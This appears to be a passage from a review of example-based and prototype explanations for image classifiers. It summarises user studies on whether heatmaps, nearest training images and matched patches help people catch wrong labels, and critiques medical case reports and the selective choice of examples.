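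| Heatmap of the most eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The eye-catching-object heatmap is a useful control because it comes from a separate network and doesn't use the classifier. People did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM, so there is no sign that Grad-CAM's information about the classifier helped them. On ImageNet, people did significantly better with training images than with either heatmap. On dogs, training images made people significantly less accurate than no explanation did, because the nearest images often showed a breed that non-experts couldn't distinguish from the correct one.

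The classifier was an ordinary network that doesn't compare images with stored examples, so the training images weren't the reason for its prediction. They could still help, because photographs of lorikeets can show someone that the bird in front of them isn't a lorikeet, whatever led the network to that label. Their usefulness on this task therefore doesn't prove that they explain the prediction faithfully.

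In a small follow-up with machine learning researchers, six people who saw training images made 76.7 per cent of their decisions correctly, compared with 68.0 per cent for five who saw Grad-CAM. The participants were experts in neural networks rather than in the objects they had to recognise, and the groups were too small to support firm conclusions.

The same study also compared people's accuracy with automatic scores for how well a heatmap located the object. The correlation was at most 0.22 and usually close to zero. A heatmap that locates the object well may therefore be no more useful to someone checking the label than one that locates it poorly.

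### Whole images and matched patches

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) used the same kind of task for classifiers that do compare images with training examples. One classifier chooses the most common label among the 20 training images nearest to the test image. Two others, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, re-rank the 50 nearest images by their five best-matching pairs of patches with the test image, then choose the most common label among the top-ranked images. These two differ in how they match patches.

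The study had 709 participants, about 60 for each condition. Participants saw up to five training images from the predicted class. For the patch-based classifiers, some groups saw boxes marking the matching patches, and others saw the same explanations without boxes. Half the labels they judged were correct.

| Classifier and explanation | ImageNet, % | Birds, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no explanation | 81.6 | 65.5 |
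| Nearest neighbours, whole images | 75.8 | 64.8 |
| EMD-Corr, without boxes | 77.7 | 64.1 |
| EMD-Corr, with boxes | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| CHM-Corr, without boxes | 77.6 | 65.7 |
| CHM-Corr, with boxes | 77.2 | 69.7 |

Adding boxes to otherwise identical explanations raised accuracy on birds by 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 for CHM-Corr. Both gains were statistically significant, but boxes made no significant difference on ImageNet. This is some of the best evidence that marking regions makes a list of training images more useful, at least for objects that people don't already recognise.

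Comparisons between classifiers are harder to interpret. The people without an explanation did best on ImageNet, but each classifier made different mistakes, so the groups judged different images.

The results for birds also depend on how often the classifier is wrong. People who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected 53.5 per cent of wrong labels, compared with 33.2 per cent for people who saw whole neighbouring images and 41.2 per cent for those who saw no explanation. But the overall averages imply that people who saw the boxes also rejected more right labels, accepting about 86 per cent of them, compared with about 96 per cent for people who saw whole images.

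Half the labels in the study were wrong. In normal use, the nearest-neighbour classifier mislabels about 145 of every 1,000 bird photographs and CHM-Corr about 167. If people accepted correct and wrong labels at the same rates as in the study, those shown whole images would catch 48 mistakes and reject 32 correct labels. Those shown CHM-Corr's boxes would catch 89 mistakes but reject 117 correct labels, making them less accurate than if they had accepted every label. The boxes would still be the better choice where missing a mistake is much worse than rejecting a correct label.

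The display also left out the neighbours that had voted for other classes. If 11 of the 20 neighbours were flycatchers and nine were phoebes, people would see five flycatchers and no phoebes, although the vote was close. The disagreement showed up only in the confidence score, which was the share of neighbours from the predicted class. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the patch explanations worked better partly because their images were more varied and some boxes fell on background, which gave people reasons for doubt.

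### Part prototypes and predicting the output

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each in *HIVE*, comparing two prototype classifiers, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with heatmaps from Grad-CAM and BagNet. In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

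| Bird classifier or heatmap | Right predictions believed, % | Wrong predictions believed, % | Correct class chosen from four, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

The last column covers only images that the model classified correctly, and random guessing would give 25 per cent. ProtoPNet had the widest gap between how often people believed its right and wrong predictions, but they still believed more than half of the wrong ones.

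For Grad-CAM and BagNet, Kim and colleagues also asked participants which class the model had predicted. When the model was wrong, participants using Grad-CAM identified its prediction 53.6 per cent of the time but chose the correct class only 26.4 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Kim and colleagues did not run this test for the prototype classifiers, so their results do not show whether part prototypes help people predict a model's output.

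They also asked people to rate how similar each prototype was to the matching patch. For ProtoTree, the ratings correlated at 0.06 with the classifier's own similarity scores. For ProtoPNet, the correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in two tasks, neither distinguishable from zero. This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that ProtoPNet can give high similarity scores to patches that don't look alike.

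Participants in these studies saw simplified versions of the models' explanations. For ProtoPNet, they saw the matching patches but not the similarity scores or weights. For ProtoTree, they made only the last two decisions in the tree, because people in pilot studies found the whole tree overwhelming. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design for hiding the scores and for grouping prototypes by class, which many of these classifiers don't do. It also argues that detailed ratings of vague ideas such as similarity are unreliable, because people use rating scales differently.

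These are good reasons not to judge ProtoPNet's full calculation by the percentages. But a full explanation has ten prototypes for one class alone, each with a heatmap, score and weight, and few people would read all of that for every photograph.

Kim and colleagues also found that participants would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. They would therefore give up more accuracy for an explanation when mistakes matter most, even though they still believed most of the wrong predictions after seeing the explanations.

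### A bird, a flower and a sheep

Wang and Sabuncu examined two mistakes made by their Nadaraya-Watson head, which compares a test image with stored training images, called support images. In one, the head misclassified a photograph of a cardinal, and the support images with the largest weights came mainly from two classes. Ranking the images by support influence put one class among the helpful images and the other among the harmful ones. This separation would appear for any photograph, because support influence is always positive for images of the true class and negative for the rest, but the ranking does show which wrong class came closest.

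In the other mistake, the classifier labelled a barbeton daisy as a sunflower. The most helpful images were barbeton daisies of other colours, and the most harmful were sunflowers that looked like the test image. Wang and Sabuncu conclude that the classifier relied on colour and shape. This is plausible, but the sunflowers also shared other features with the daisy, such as petals around a dark centre or a similar background. Changing the daisy's colour and recalculating the weights would test the idea directly.

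They suggest that a user who sees such a list could correct the label or remove the confusing images from the store. Removing the sunflowers would fix the classification of this photograph, but it would also make real sunflowers harder to recognise.

Bacha and George traced a network's misclassification of a sheep as a dog to two training photographs. They ranked the training images by gradient cosine similarity and took the two most harmful, those expected to raise the test loss most if the network trained on them again. One showed a dalmatian, which they thought resembled the sheep. The other showed a dog and a sheep, and the influence heatmap highlighted the dog.

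A training image labelled "dog" tends to count as harmful here because training on it raises the dog score, so it is unsurprising that dogs appear at the bottom of the ranking. The heatmap over the mixed photograph is more informative, since it could have highlighted the sheep. But Bacha and George did not remove either photograph and retrain the network. The network might still have labelled the sheep "dog" without them, because the training set contained many other dogs.

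Kenny and colleagues give a similar example in which a network labelled a zebra "fence". Their method highlighted blue background and grass in the test image and linked them to similar regions in photographs of fences. They conclude that the network had learned to associate these backgrounds with fences. One could test this by placing the same zebra on a different background and seeing whether the label changes.

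### A chest X-ray model and other medical uses

Wolf and colleagues trained SIC, which adds up an image's similarities to a few support images, to detect lung opacity in chest X-rays. The contribution map for one support image was unusual because it covered most of the X-ray instead of a particular area, and this led to a further check. That support image gave almost no evidence for two correct predictions but much more for a wrong one. In another misclassified X-ray, it supplied the only substantial evidence for the correct class.

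Wolf and colleagues then plotted the embeddings, found that this support image lay very close to one from the other class, and concluded that the encoder had not separated the classes well. The plot used t-SNE, which compresses many dimensions into two and can distort distances, so the cosine between the two embeddings would have been stronger evidence. A diffuse map isn't always a fault either, since ProtoPFaith's maps of pneumonia prototypes were also broad. They did not report retraining the model to see whether better separation would fix its mistakes.

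Some of SIC's heatmaps were compared with boxes that annotators had drawn around lung opacities, and the highlighted areas often overlapped with the boxes. This tests whether the model relies on medically sensible areas of the image, but not whether the explanation helps a radiologist. No study with clinicians is reported.

Santiago, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *Global and Local Explanations for Skin Cancer Diagnosis Using Prototypes*, built a classifier for eight kinds of skin lesion. It compares the whole image with one set of prototypes and patches of the image with another, then combines the results. They trained and tested it on the 25,331 images of the ISIC 2019 collection. With the DenseNet169 encoder, its balanced accuracy was 75.0 per cent, compared with 74.7 for an ordinary network and 55.2 for ProtoPNet.

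The classifier explains a diagnosis by showing similar training images from the predicted class and heatmaps of the matching patches. In one example, it labelled a melanoma as a harmless mole. A doctor would then see photographs of similar moles, which could make the mistake more convincing. This is a concern because people in the bird study who saw similar images from the predicted class rejected only a third of wrong labels. Showing the nearest melanomas beside the moles might help, but that would need testing too.

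Santiago and colleagues did not test the explanations with clinicians, leaving a user study to future work. Other researchers have built case-based classifiers for mammograms. The relevant test for any of these systems would be to have doctors diagnose the same cases with and without the explanation, and to count both the mistakes they catch and the correct diagnoses they abandon. Kim and colleagues also call for studies with domain experts, since none of their own tasks involved professional bird-watchers.

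### The choice of examples

Researchers who publish a case report have usually looked at many explanations and chosen one that makes sense. Kim and colleagues note that papers often argue for a method's interpretability with a few such examples. Unless the researchers state how many explanations they examined, readers can't tell whether a clear example is typical.

Most pairs of images have something in common. If an unrelated training image has a 20 per cent chance of sharing some striking feature with a test image, a list of ten such images has an 89 per cent chance of containing at least one match. For a misclassified sheep, the mistake might seem to be explained by the sheep's colouring if the list contained a spotted dog, or equally by its wool if the list contained a white poodle.

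These explanations are also hard to disprove just by looking. Wolf and colleagues suggest that SIC assigned an extra label to a photograph of a person because a martial arts logo resembled a drink's logo. This could be right, but other parts of the photograph may also have contributed, and only altering the logo would show how much it mattered.

Choosing the cases at random before looking at the explanations would make a case report more informative. Readers could also compare the top-ranked training image with a random image of the same class without knowing which is which. If they find equally plausible reasons why each image was influential, the resemblance is not evidence for the ranking.
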